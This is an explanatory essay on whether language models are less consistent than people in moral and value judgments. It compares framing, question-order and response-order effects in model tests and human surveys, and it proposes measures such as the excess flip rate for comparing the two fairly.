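# Are language models less consistent than people in their value judgments?

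## What is being compared, and why a human baseline is needed

A value judgment says what is right or wrong, better or worse, or what someone ought to do or may do. People may change their value judgments when a question is reworded, when another question comes first, or simply because they are asked on a different day. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change their answers too, and critics often take this as proof that the models have no stable values. Whether it proves that depends a good deal on how often people change their answers.

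The trolley problem is the usual test case. A runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) varied the wording of such dilemmas. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the text described it as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014) stresses in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that everyone knew five would live and one would die. So a person who called the action right after reading "saves five" might have called it wrong after reading "kills one". A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same situation in different words.

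Framing also changes the choices of some language models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) described a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people and asked six models to choose between a certain result and a gamble. They described the same certain result as 200 people being saved in one version and 400 dying in the other. Three more scenarios, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, had the same structure. Across all four, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option in every run when the results were described as gains, but in only 38% of runs when they were described as losses. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate fell from 84% to 5%. These figures are for models that saw only the scenario, and most of the gaps shrank when models were given extra information to read. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Chandramouli and Gernand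 also cite an experiment by Ge and colleagues on 20 models, in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Llama 4 Maverick's swing of 79 points may mean that the model has no view on the matter. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) treats consistency as a necessary condition for having a value. That seems right, since a value that reversed with every rewording would not be much of a value. But the condition cannot be perfect consistency, because hardly anyone would meet it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a trolley case and a disease scenario much like the one above, and found substantial framing effects in them too. We don't conclude from this that philosophers have no moral values. To conclude that a model has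 no view because its answer reversed, we therefore need to compare it with people, whom we already credit with values, and show that it reverses more often than they do or over smaller changes.

Human framing effects do not excuse whatever a model does, since in Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments the effects were not always large and sometimes did not appear. The human figure must also come from a comparable test. Chandramouli and Gernand also questioned 198 students, and among decisions made after reading little or no extra information, they found a gap of 19 points between gain and loss scenarios. This is smaller than the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points, but the tests differed. The models saw every topic framed both ways, while every student read about the outbreak and the fund as gains and then about the storm and the wildfire as losses, so the students' gap mixes the effect of wording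 with those of topic and order.

That leaves three questions. How consistent are people? Are models more or less consistent than people when both answer the same questions? And how consistent should an AI system be, given that people are far from perfectly consistent?

### What a tester can change

Answers to a question can change with its wording, and also with which question came before it. The second kind of change is called a question-order effect. Demaree-Cotton describes a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron in which participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Some participants read first that the buyer was a stranger, then an acquaintance, then a friend. Others read the versions in reverse. In the group that began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse when the victim was a friend, compared with 66% in the group that began with the friend.

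A response-order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the answer options. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked models about the trolley problem with the instruction to answer "Yes or No", and then again with "No or Yes". GPT-4o-mini's share of yes answers fell from 100% to 88%.

A tester can also ask the same question again without changing it, and the other numbers are hard to interpret without this baseline. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Depending on the model, three identical runs failed to agree on 4% to 13% of the posts. Trivial edits, such as different weather or an irrelevant extra sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling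 the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Much of the 7.5% may be variation that would occur without any edit. It is difficult to say how much, because the repetition figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while the edit figure compares one new verdict with the most common of the three. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four, the edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, while identical runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts, so the edits seem to have some effect on that model.

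The placement of instructions can also affect a model's verdict. On a smaller set of posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which holds instructions for the whole conversation, and 22.5% of verdicts changed.

### When an answer ought to change

Counting changed answers as failures makes sense only if the answers should have stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton explains why they sometimes should. Someone who judges that turning the trolley is wrong is committed to the same judgment if she hears the story in a Scottish accent, since the accent has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. On this account, whether the act is described as "kills one" or "saves five" has no bearing either. If a person would call the act wrong under one description and not wrong under the other, at least one of the two judgments is mistaken, even if we don't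 know which.

Other edits are just as small but change the facts. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people regard a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and they accept traps for rats but not for stray cats. A respondent who gave the same answer to both versions would look perfectly consistent but would have ignored a change that matters to the judgment.

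Many edits fall somewhere between a change of style and a new fact. In one variation, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the narrator add that this was not the first time he had reacted this way. A model that then blames him more may be responding sensibly to evidence about his character, or it may be responding to a self-critical tone, and we can't tell which from the changed verdict alone.

When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, it said yes to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time, but it said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals or unclear replies, which made up 69% of the responses to the first question, rather than from "no" answers. The two questions are also arguably different. A person can consistently think that an act is permitted but not right, as in the title of *It's not right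 but it's permitted*, a study of wording effects on moral judgment. A person can also think an act permissible and decline to recommend it. Himmelreich describes his reformulations as semantically equivalent, which seems too strong for this pair.

GPT-4o-mini shows how hard such cases are to settle. In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path, it endorsed pushing in 92% of runs when asked about permissibility and in at most 7% under the other wordings. This could be a coherent position, or it could be a yes–no bias, which is a preference for one of the two words regardless of the action it stands for. Bias is possible because the same model answered "yes" to the trolley question even when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped.

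Sometimes people disagree on moral grounds about whether a difference between two versions of a question is relevant. *OMIT the Action* (2026) presents an injured deer and a friend who could put it down. In one version the friend is waiting for instructions, and the respondent decides whether to have him proceed. In the other he is about to act, and the respondent decides whether to stop him. Both outcomes are available in both versions, but if the respondent does nothing, the deer is put down only in the second. A respondent who leans towards whatever follows from doing nothing may have an omission bias, which means preferring a harm that comes from inaction to an equal or smaller harm that comes from acting. But many moral philosophers think the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters, so a tester who scores every such change of answer as an error is taking a side in that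 moral dispute.

### Comparing groups, and asking the same person twice

Most human experiments on framing give each wording to a different group. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* randomly assigned 591 undergraduates to 12 groups, one for each combination of two dilemmas, three wordings (positive, neutral and negative) and two numbers of workers in danger. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between groups given different wordings is evidence that the wording caused it. These experiments measure a net shift, which is the difference between the shares of people who give a particular answer under two wordings.

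A net shift describes a change between groups, so using it to estimate how many individuals would change their answers requires an assumption. Demaree-Cotton imagines that 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another, and reasons that 70 in every 100 would have answered differently under the other frame. This assumes that everyone affected by the wording changes their answer in the same direction, since opposite changes cancel out. If half of each group calls the act right, the net shift is zero, which could happen if nobody's answer depended on the wording or if everybody's did.

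To see who changes, a researcher has to ask the same person both versions. The flip rate is how often the two answers are opposite. Moore and colleagues did this with 81 people, who each answered one question per topic and all its paraphrases. But people who see both versions together notice the connection. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) found that people judged the trolley and footbridge dilemmas more consistently when they considered them at the same time. A flip rate from a single sitting therefore probably understates how much wording affects people who see only one version. Leaving a week or two between the versions lets memory fade, though it also gives people time to change their minds for good reasons.

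Asking the same question on two occasions measures test–retest reliability. Psychologists usually report it as a correlation between the two sets of answers, where 1 means the pattern matches perfectly. But a correlation can overstate consistency. If everyone became two points harsher on a seven-point scale, it would still be 1, although every answer had changed. The retest flip rate, the share of respondents who give opposite answers to the same question on the two occasions, is easier to compare with the effect of changing the wording.

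### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a question offers options A and B, the model's answer probabilities are the probabilities of "A" and "B" just before it answers. Testers can sometimes read these directly, as Moore and colleagues did, and see how close the model was to choosing the other option, which a person's single answer doesn't show.

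A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. At temperature 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged, so A comes up about 70 times in 100 and two runs disagree 42% of the time. At temperature 0, it always takes the likelier option, so runs never disagree. At 0.4, the value van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, A comes up about 89 times in 100 and two runs disagree about 19% of the time. The model is the same in all three cases. The disagreement they measured when repeating a prompt exactly would presumably have been higher at temperature 1.

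Testers are losing some of this control. OpenRouter's documentation (2026), which covers a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists Claude 4.7 Opus as ignoring any temperature setting. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message restricting the temperature to the default of 1. Another user, in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that one GPT-5 chat model did not return its answer probabilities. When the probabilities are unavailable, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 answers to each of 200 posts.

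Asking a question repeatedly works better with models than with people because a model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Chandramouli and Gernand opened a fresh conversation for every run, so a model's earlier answers could not affect its response when the same outbreak was described in different words. But a thousand runs of one model describe one respondent very precisely, rather than sampling a thousand respondents. As Himmelreich points out, the runs all come from a single source and so are not statistically independent.

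Even the same model may answer differently on different days. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on two dates nine days apart. The share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although the version number was identical and the rate was stable within each session. He suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around the model, which outsiders cannot inspect.

A model's stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a fine-tuned model, the kind people talk to in a chatbot, is trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Moore and colleagues tested several models in both forms, which lets them check whether fine-tuning makes value judgments more or less consistent.

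## Choosing a measure that means the same for people and models

Suppose 60% of one group of people say yes to a moral question, and 45% of another group say yes to a reworded version. A model answers both versions of a hundred such questions and changes its answer on 40 of them. These results don't show that the model is less consistent than people, because the people's 15 points are a net shift and the model's 40% is a flip rate. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net shift, so people with a net shift of 15 points may well have a flip rate above 40%.

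### What a net shift leaves open

Let x be the share of people who would say yes to both wordings. Since 60% say yes to the first wording and 45% to the second, 60% − x would say yes only to the first and 45% − x only to the second. These two groups are the people who flip, so the flip rate is their sum, 105% − 2x.

We can't calculate x exactly from the experiment, because nobody answered both versions, but the two shares limit it. It can be at most 45%, because only 45% say yes to the second wording. In that case the flip rate is 15%, and everyone who changes goes from yes to no. Since 60% and 45% add up to 105%, at least 5% of people must say yes both times. If x is 5%, the flip rate is 95%. For any two shares a and b, the flip rate is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

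*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), a statistics paper, proves that bounds of this kind are sharp for yes-or-no outcomes, meaning that the two shares alone cannot narrow them. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studied the same problem in online experiments, where a company shows two versions of a page to different users. He proved that even data from an unlimited number of people would leave a range of possible values, except in special cases such as when everybody responds to one version in the same way.

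Knowing more about the people does narrow the range of possible flip rates. Suppose half of them are religious, and that rewording the question moves the religious half from 95% yes to 85% and the other half from 25% to 5%. The overall shares are still 60% and 45%, but the flip rate must be between 10% and 20% in the religious half and between 20% and 30% in the other, so overall it is between 15% and 25%. Groups rarely divide this neatly, and with weaker predictors the range stays wide.

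Demaree-Cotton reads net shifts as if everyone affected moved in the same direction, which amounts to taking the bottom of the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that giving each wording to a different group cannot show accurately how large framing effects are, so they gave both wordings to the same people.

### Subtracting the noise

Some people who answer both versions would have changed their answer even if the question had stayed the same. Take a respondent, human or model, who says yes with probability p under one wording and q under the other, and whose first answer has no influence on the second. The two answers differ if the respondent says yes and then no, or no and then yes. The flip rate across wordings is therefore

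p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Asking the first wording twice gives a retest flip rate of 2p(1 − p), and asking the second twice gives 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the flip rate across wordings leaves

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

This remainder is the excess flip rate, the part of the flip rate that the rewording adds. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.45, the respondent flips 51% of the time across wordings and 48.75% of the time when the wording stays the same, so the excess is 2.25 points. Almost all of the flips would have happened without the rewording, but a tester who saw only the 51% might conclude that the rewording reverses half of this respondent's answers.

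Repeating only one of the wordings can give the wrong answer. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the flip rate across wordings is 50%, and so is the retest flip rate for the first wording. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, which suggests that the rewording had no effect, although it raised the chance of a yes by 40 points. The retest flip rate for the second wording is 18%, so the average of the two retest rates is 34%, and subtracting that average from 50% gives the correct excess of 16 points.

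The tester also has to count noise and flips the same way. If a model gives one of two possible verdicts 90% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, and a new run will differ from the most common verdict of three earlier runs about 12% of the time. In their study of Reddit quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the three-run count for noise but the comparison with the most common verdict for edits. With two possible verdicts, measuring noise the second way would give between one third and two thirds of the three-run figure. For GPT-4.1, that lowers the noise from 3.9% to between 1.3% and 2.6%, so the trivial edits seem to account for about 5 or 6 points of its 7.3% flip rate. This is only an estimate, since the models could choose among five verdicts and the noise figures come from the unedited posts alone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva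 describe the effect of such edits as largely within the noise, but this seems to understate the effect for GPT-4.1.

Researchers can't measure a person's p and q directly, because no one will answer the same question a hundred times. But two answers per person are enough to estimate the average of (p − q)² across people, if researchers randomly assign them to three groups. One group answers the first wording twice, another answers the second wording twice, and the third answers each wording once. The estimate is the third group's flip rate minus the average of the other two groups' flip rates. If all three groups wait equally long between answers, ordinary changes of mind will largely cancel out.

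Careless answers cancel out of the excess too. In the survey by Moore and colleagues, 30 of 195 participants failed attention checks that asked them to pick out a particular word from each question. If those 30 had stayed in the sample and answered at random, they would have added nearly 8 points to the raw flip rate but nothing to the excess.

However, measuring the excess requires many more people than measuring the net shift. With about 90 people per wording, a net shift of 15 points is twice its standard error. If everyone's probabilities were 0.60 under one wording and 0.45 under the other, the excess would be 2.25 points, and reaching the same level would take about 4,000 pairs of answers across wordings and another 4,000 pairs to the same wording. Asking each person about many different dilemmas reduces the number of people needed. Fewer are also needed when people's views are firm,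 because there is less noise to subtract.

### How the choice of answer changes the result

A model's flip rate also depends on the temperature. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under the other. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it answers yes to the first wording and no to the second. Its flip rate is 100%, its retest flip rate is zero, and the excess is 100 points. At temperature 1, the flip rate is 50.5% and the retest flip rate is 49.5%, so the excess is one point. At 0.4, the temperature van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the probabilities become about 0.62 and 0.38, and the excess is six points.

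Temperature 0 can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. If rewording a question lowers the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers yes to both versions at temperature 0 and appears unaffected. At temperature 1, its answers differ between the two wordings 16 percentage points more often than between repeats of the same wording.

People have no temperature setting, but someone torn between two answers will presumably give one on some days and the other on other days. A model at temperature 1 comes closest to this, because its answers vary as much as its probabilities imply. Temperature 0 turns a slight leaning into a fixed answer, and no human survey does that. However, a study of what users of a particular product will see should use that product's setting.

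A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate (p − q)² from a single reading of each wording. This works poorly if the probabilities are saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that they show almost nothing about how firm the judgment is. It doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning the model happened to write in that run. For these models, the tester has to run each wording many times.

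Squaring the difference between the observed shares overstates the excess. With ten runs per wording and a true probability of 0.5 for both wordings, chance alone produces an average excess of five percentage points. The tester can avoid this by counting disagreements between pairs of runs, both across the two wordings and within each, and subtracting as before.

### What the other measures hide

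The excess flip rate also has a weakness, because squaring shrinks small effects. If a rewording lowers everyone's probability of saying yes by 15 points, the excess is only 2.25 points. If it moves 15 in every 100 people from a certain yes to a certain no and leaves the rest unchanged, the excess is 15 points. The net shift is 15 points in both cases. Researchers should report the net shift as well, both for this reason and because the excess does not show which answer the new wording favours.

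The correlations that psychologists usually report can miss a change that everyone shares, and they can also make stable judgments look unstable. If everybody rates an act of cruelty as 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale, and who gives which rating varies at random from week to week, the correlation between weeks will be about zero, even though nobody ever came close to approving of the act. Correlation depends on how much people differ from one another, so the same amount of individual wavering produces a high correlation on a divisive question and a low one where people nearly agree. A single model has no group of respondents to correlate, so a tester can only correlate its ratings across questions, and the result then depends on how varied the questions are.

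Another measure counts reversals across the midpoint of the scale. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, a move from 3 to 5 is a reversal. This is close to what people usually mean by changing one's mind, and it can be applied to both people and models. But it ignores a move from 1 to 3, which is just as large, and a move from 4 to 7, which is a change from no view to a strong one.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole distributions of answers. Let P and Q be the answer probabilities under the two wordings, and M their average. The divergence of P from M measures how poorly M describes answers drawn from P. It is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability under P times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the divergences of P and Q from M. It is 0 when the wordings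 produce identical distributions and 1 when they produce opposite answers with certainty. It also works for questions with more than two options.

This table shows how the measures treat the same changes in probability.

| Probability of yes under each wording | Flip rate | Average retest flip rate | Excess flip rate | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
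| 0.55 and 0.45 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point | 0.007 | opposite |
| 0.60 and 0.45 | 51% | 48.75% | 2.25 points | 0.016 | opposite |
| 0.99 and 0.84 | 16.7% | 14.4% | 2.25 points | 0.062 | the same |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 45.5% | 29.5% | 16 points | 0.17 | the same |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 1 | opposite |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is nearly four times as large for a fall of 15 points from 0.99 as for the same fall from 0.60. One could defend this weighting, since a respondent who was almost certain and now has doubts has arguably changed more than one who was already wavering. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell that the weighting is there.

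Moore and colleagues used a version of this measure for several paraphrases at once. They found the distribution closest to all the answers and averaged the answers' divergences from it. For questions with two answers, their score has a maximum of about 0.46, which matches the square root of the divergence rather than the divergence itself. Taking square roots makes small differences look larger. A change from 0.60 to 0.45 would score about 11% of the maximum with the square root and about 1% without it.

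A larger problem is that Moore and colleagues scored models on answer probabilities and people on yes-or-no answers, which the measure treats as certain. A person whose leaning toward yes fell from 0.55 to 0.45 could answer yes and then no, and would be scored as having completely reversed. A model with the same leanings would score close to zero for inconsistency. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency. The gap between people and models narrowed when they instead used entropy, which measures how mixed a set of answers is, and calculated it from only each model's most likely answers. Entropy has its own flaws. It gives two opposite answers the same score whether the respondent was certain or almost undecided, and one dissenting answer out of nine brings it to half its maximum.

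The simplest remedy is to draw one answer per wording from the model and score it as one would score a person's. The excess flip rate seems the best main measure for comparing people with models because it requires only plain answers and means the same thing for both.

### One model is one respondent

A model that answers yes in 60 of 100 runs is wavering, whereas 100 people who split 60 to 40 are disagreeing with each other. Those people might all hold firm views and give the same answers next week, in which case the group's retest flip rate would be zero, compared with 48% for the model.

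Running the same questions more times also reveals little about how the model would answer other questions. Even with a thousand runs on each of ten dilemmas, a different ten might give a different result. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about value judgments in general should usually add more questions rather than more runs.

The same confusion can arise with people if a researcher pools their answers before measuring consistency. Suppose half the participants firmly support euthanasia and half firmly oppose it. The pooled answers would be as mixed as possible, even though every participant is perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues avoided this by scoring each participant separately and averaging the scores.

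A model's consistency should be compared with that of individual people. Ideally, researchers would have enough answers from each person, across many questions, to see how much consistency varies between people. They could then report where the model falls in that range, for example that it is more consistent than 30% of people. An average human score can't show this, because a model that scores below the average may still be well within the normal human range.

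Comparing a model with a population makes sense when the model is used to represent one. Some researchers use models to simulate survey respondents or the users of a social media platform, and Moore and colleagues point out that a model that changes its answers may be preferable for this purpose because it represents a varied population better. If 60% of people support a policy, a useful simulation should support it in about 60% of runs, so a high retest flip rate is not a flaw. A fair test checks whether the spread of the model's answers matches the spread across people, and whether rewording the question shifts both by the same amount.

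### What people remember

The formula for the excess flip rate assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. With a model, the tester can ensure this by starting a fresh conversation and switching off any feature that carries notes between conversations. People may remember their first answer and may repeat it to save effort or appear consistent. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, warn that this makes people look more consistent, and survey questions more reliable, than they are.

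It is hard to establish how often people repeat an answer because they remember it, since they may also repeat it because they haven't changed their mind, or by chance. Researchers therefore ask people whether they remember their answer, and compare how often those who say yes repeat it with how often the others do. In an experiment reported in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020), 60% of respondents could reproduce their answer after about 20 minutes, but only an estimated 17% did so because of memory. Neither a longer wait within the same survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory reduced the effect.

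Waiting weeks or months works better. Rettig and Struminskaya cite an earlier study in which about 70% of respondents repeated their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In their own study, members of a German survey panel tried to recall answers they had given four months earlier on an 11-point scale. Some could, but a considerably smaller share than in studies that repeated questions within a single survey. Respondents were more likely to remember answers at the ends of the scale, so memory may make people with extreme views look even steadier than they are.

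Memory does not always hide framing effects. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, ran three experiments in which the same people saw both versions of a choice. They could measure framing effects even with no delay or filler questions between the two versions, and they found no convincing evidence that adding either improved the test. The experiments tested framing in general, and people might try harder to look consistent on moral questions. Still, the result suggests that a human flip rate measured in one sitting has some value, even if it is probably too low.

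Subtracting the retest flip rate does not remove the problem, because people may remember an answer better when they see the same words again. In a group where everyone has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45 for the two wordings, the true excess is 2.25 points. If 30% of them remember and repeat their answer when the wording is the same, but only 10% do so when it has changed, the retest flip rate falls from 48.75% to 34.1%, while the flip rate across wordings falls only from 51% to 45.9%. The measured excess is then almost 12 points, about five times the true figure. A long interval between questions reduces this error in the human data. Alternatively, the tester can ask the model both versions in the same conversation, where its earlier answer remains in view, so that its situation is more like a person's. That would be the closer match for Moore and colleagues' participants, who took a median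 of two and a half minutes to complete the whole survey.

### The order of decisions

Researchers should first decide what claim the study is meant to support, because that determines whether to compare the model with individuals or with a population. They should then choose the rewordings and explain why each one should leave the answer unchanged. It is best to write this down before collecting any answers, because afterwards it is tempting to call a rewording irrelevant because it changed the model's answers, or relevant because it changed people's answers.

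The next step is to choose an answer format, which should be the same for people and models. If people have to answer yes or no and can't abstain, so should the model, and the tester needs a rule for refusals that applies to both. The tester should settle these points before fixing the temperature, the number of runs, and how long people wait between their two answers. A small trial helps at this point, because the number of people needed depends on how often they change their answers when nothing has changed.

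*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers should report tests of their systems' chemical and biological capabilities, is a useful template for reporting the results. Under its rules for human baselines, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources participants could use, and any differences from the test the AI system took. They should briefly justify summarising the human results with any measure other than the mean or the one they used for the model. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible.

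The standard is for tests of ability, where a higher score is better and experts make the natural comparison group. No group is obviously expert at making consistent value judgments, so researchers need to justify their choice of participants. Students, paid online workers and professional philosophers may differ in how often they change their answers. A study of value judgments should also report the retest flip rate for each wording, separately for people and models, so that readers can work out the excess.

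## How inconsistent people are in surveys

In 1941, the American researcher Donald Rugg published an experiment in which he asked some people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to CBS News, 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. Not allowing a speech seems to mean the same as forbidding it, so changing the verb shifted the result by 21 percentage points.

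Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Some people may also understand the two wordings differently, taking "forbid" to mean passing a law and "not allow" to mean refusing a permit. The experiment can't settle which version gets closer to what people think. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that an opinion question, unlike a question about someone's wages, has no true answer that can be looked up elsewhere. Researchers can only give different versions to similar groups and see whether the results agree.

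Rugg's effect reappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment in 36 samples from ten countries (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022, *Lack of replication or generalization?*). Some wording effects depend much more on who is answering. In 1974, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a person who opposes all churches and religion and wants to make a speech in their town. When the question was whether he should be "allowed to speak", 65.8% said yes, compared with 71.7% when it was whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak".

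Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment four decades later with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. The word "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They argue that the word has this effect only where people value freedom especially highly. Because the effect differs between countries, there is no single human figure to compare with a language model's, and a model has no nationality that would determine which country's figure to use.

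### When one question changes the answer to the next

In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist news reporters should be allowed into the United States to report back to their own countries. Only 37% said yes. In another group, which was first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting the Communist reporters. This 36-point shift is far larger than the one Rugg found.

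The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just demanded access for American reporters finds it hard to refuse the same access to the other side. The earlier question brings up a relevant reason, so a person who changes her answer on noticing it may be thinking more clearly than before. But the change in answers suggests that many of the people who weren't asked the earlier question had no settled view.

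The 1948 figure is also a poor guide to what would happen today. Silber and colleagues describe 36 repetitions, most of which asked about North Korea or another country instead of the Communist ones. The effect was clear when the researchers pooled all the samples, but only 36% of the individual samples showed a significant effect.

Schuman and Presser's book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) reports an order effect on a more plainly moral question. About 61% of Americans agreed that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, but about 48% agreed when they had just answered a question about abortion in cases where the baby would probably have a serious defect. Not wanting another child presumably looked like a weaker reason next to a serious defect.

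Earlier questions don't push answers in any one direction. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, reanalysed several Gallup polls that asked two similar questions in both orders:

| Judgment | Share agreeing when asked first | Share agreeing when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Newt Gingrich is honest (1995) | 48% | 41% |
| Bob Dole is honest (1995) | 69% | 71% |
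| Many or almost all white people dislike black people (1996) | 42% | 54% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people (1996) | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame (1999) | 66% | 54% |
| Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame (1999) | 48% | 36% |

Gingrich and Dole moved further apart, both figures for racial hostility rose, and both baseball players lost support. Before rounding, the shifts range from 2.7 to 12.7 points. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll with a shift in the same range. In that poll, 78% of people were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% when people had just given their opinion of George W. Bush's performance as president.

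### Clinton and Gore

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the question about Gore first. Clinton was called honest by 50% of the people who were asked about him first, and Gore by 68% of the people who were asked about him first. When the same question came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore. The gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3, as if people were judging the second man partly by their answer about the first.

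Wang and Busemeyer also give the combinations of answers, counting only people who said yes or no to both questions:

| Who is honest | Clinton asked about first | Gore asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Asking about Gore first made people more likely to say both men were honest and less likely to say neither was. But the share who gave different answers about the two men hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. These percentages didn't have to be so close, since they come from different groups of people.

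This poll alone would be weak evidence of a general rule, because with about 440 people in each group, chance could easily separate the two rates by five points. However, *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) found strong support for the same regularity in 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and in two laboratory experiments.

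The researchers looked for this pattern because Wang and Busemeyer had derived it from quantum probability, the mathematics physicists use for measurements whose order matters. Their model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length one, and each possible answer as a direction (or, in the full version, a set of directions). The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. After the person answers, the arrow points along the answer she gave, and this new direction determines the probabilities of her answers to the next question.

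Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with a simple case in which, when asked about each man first, 70% of people would call Clinton honest and 96% would call Gore honest. The directions for the two "yes" answers are 45 degrees apart, so after either answer about one man, the probability of a yes about the other is 50%. The gap between the two men therefore disappears when each is asked about second. The two answers differ half the time in either order. In the general model, the chance that the answers differ is the same in both orders for any starting arrow and any pair of questions, and this prediction has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data.

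The rule failed for the two baseball players. The share of people who answered differently about the two was 34% when Rose came first and 19% when Jackson did. Wang and Busemeyer say they would expect this, because the interviewers described each player's gambling offences just before asking about him, whereas in the model only the previous answer changes the context. The exception is reasonable, but it limits the rule to surveys that give people no new information between the questions.

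Does the pattern show that people think in a quantum way? It doesn't, because a much simpler process also produces it. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, considers respondents who repeat their first answer with some fixed probability r, and otherwise answer the second question just as they would have if it had come first. If the chances of a yes to the two questions are a and b when each comes first, the answers differ with probability

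(1 − r)[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the order makes no difference. Nothing in this process resembles quantum theory.

Simple repetition can't be the whole explanation either. It would always move the two results towards each other by equal amounts, but the results for Gingrich and Dole moved apart, and both figures for racial hostility rose. Kang also notes that repetition would produce larger order effects where the two results start further apart, and that Wang, Solloway and colleagues found almost no such relationship. The regularity does still rule out some explanations. If people repeated a yes more readily than a no, for example, the rate of differing answers would usually depend on which question came first.

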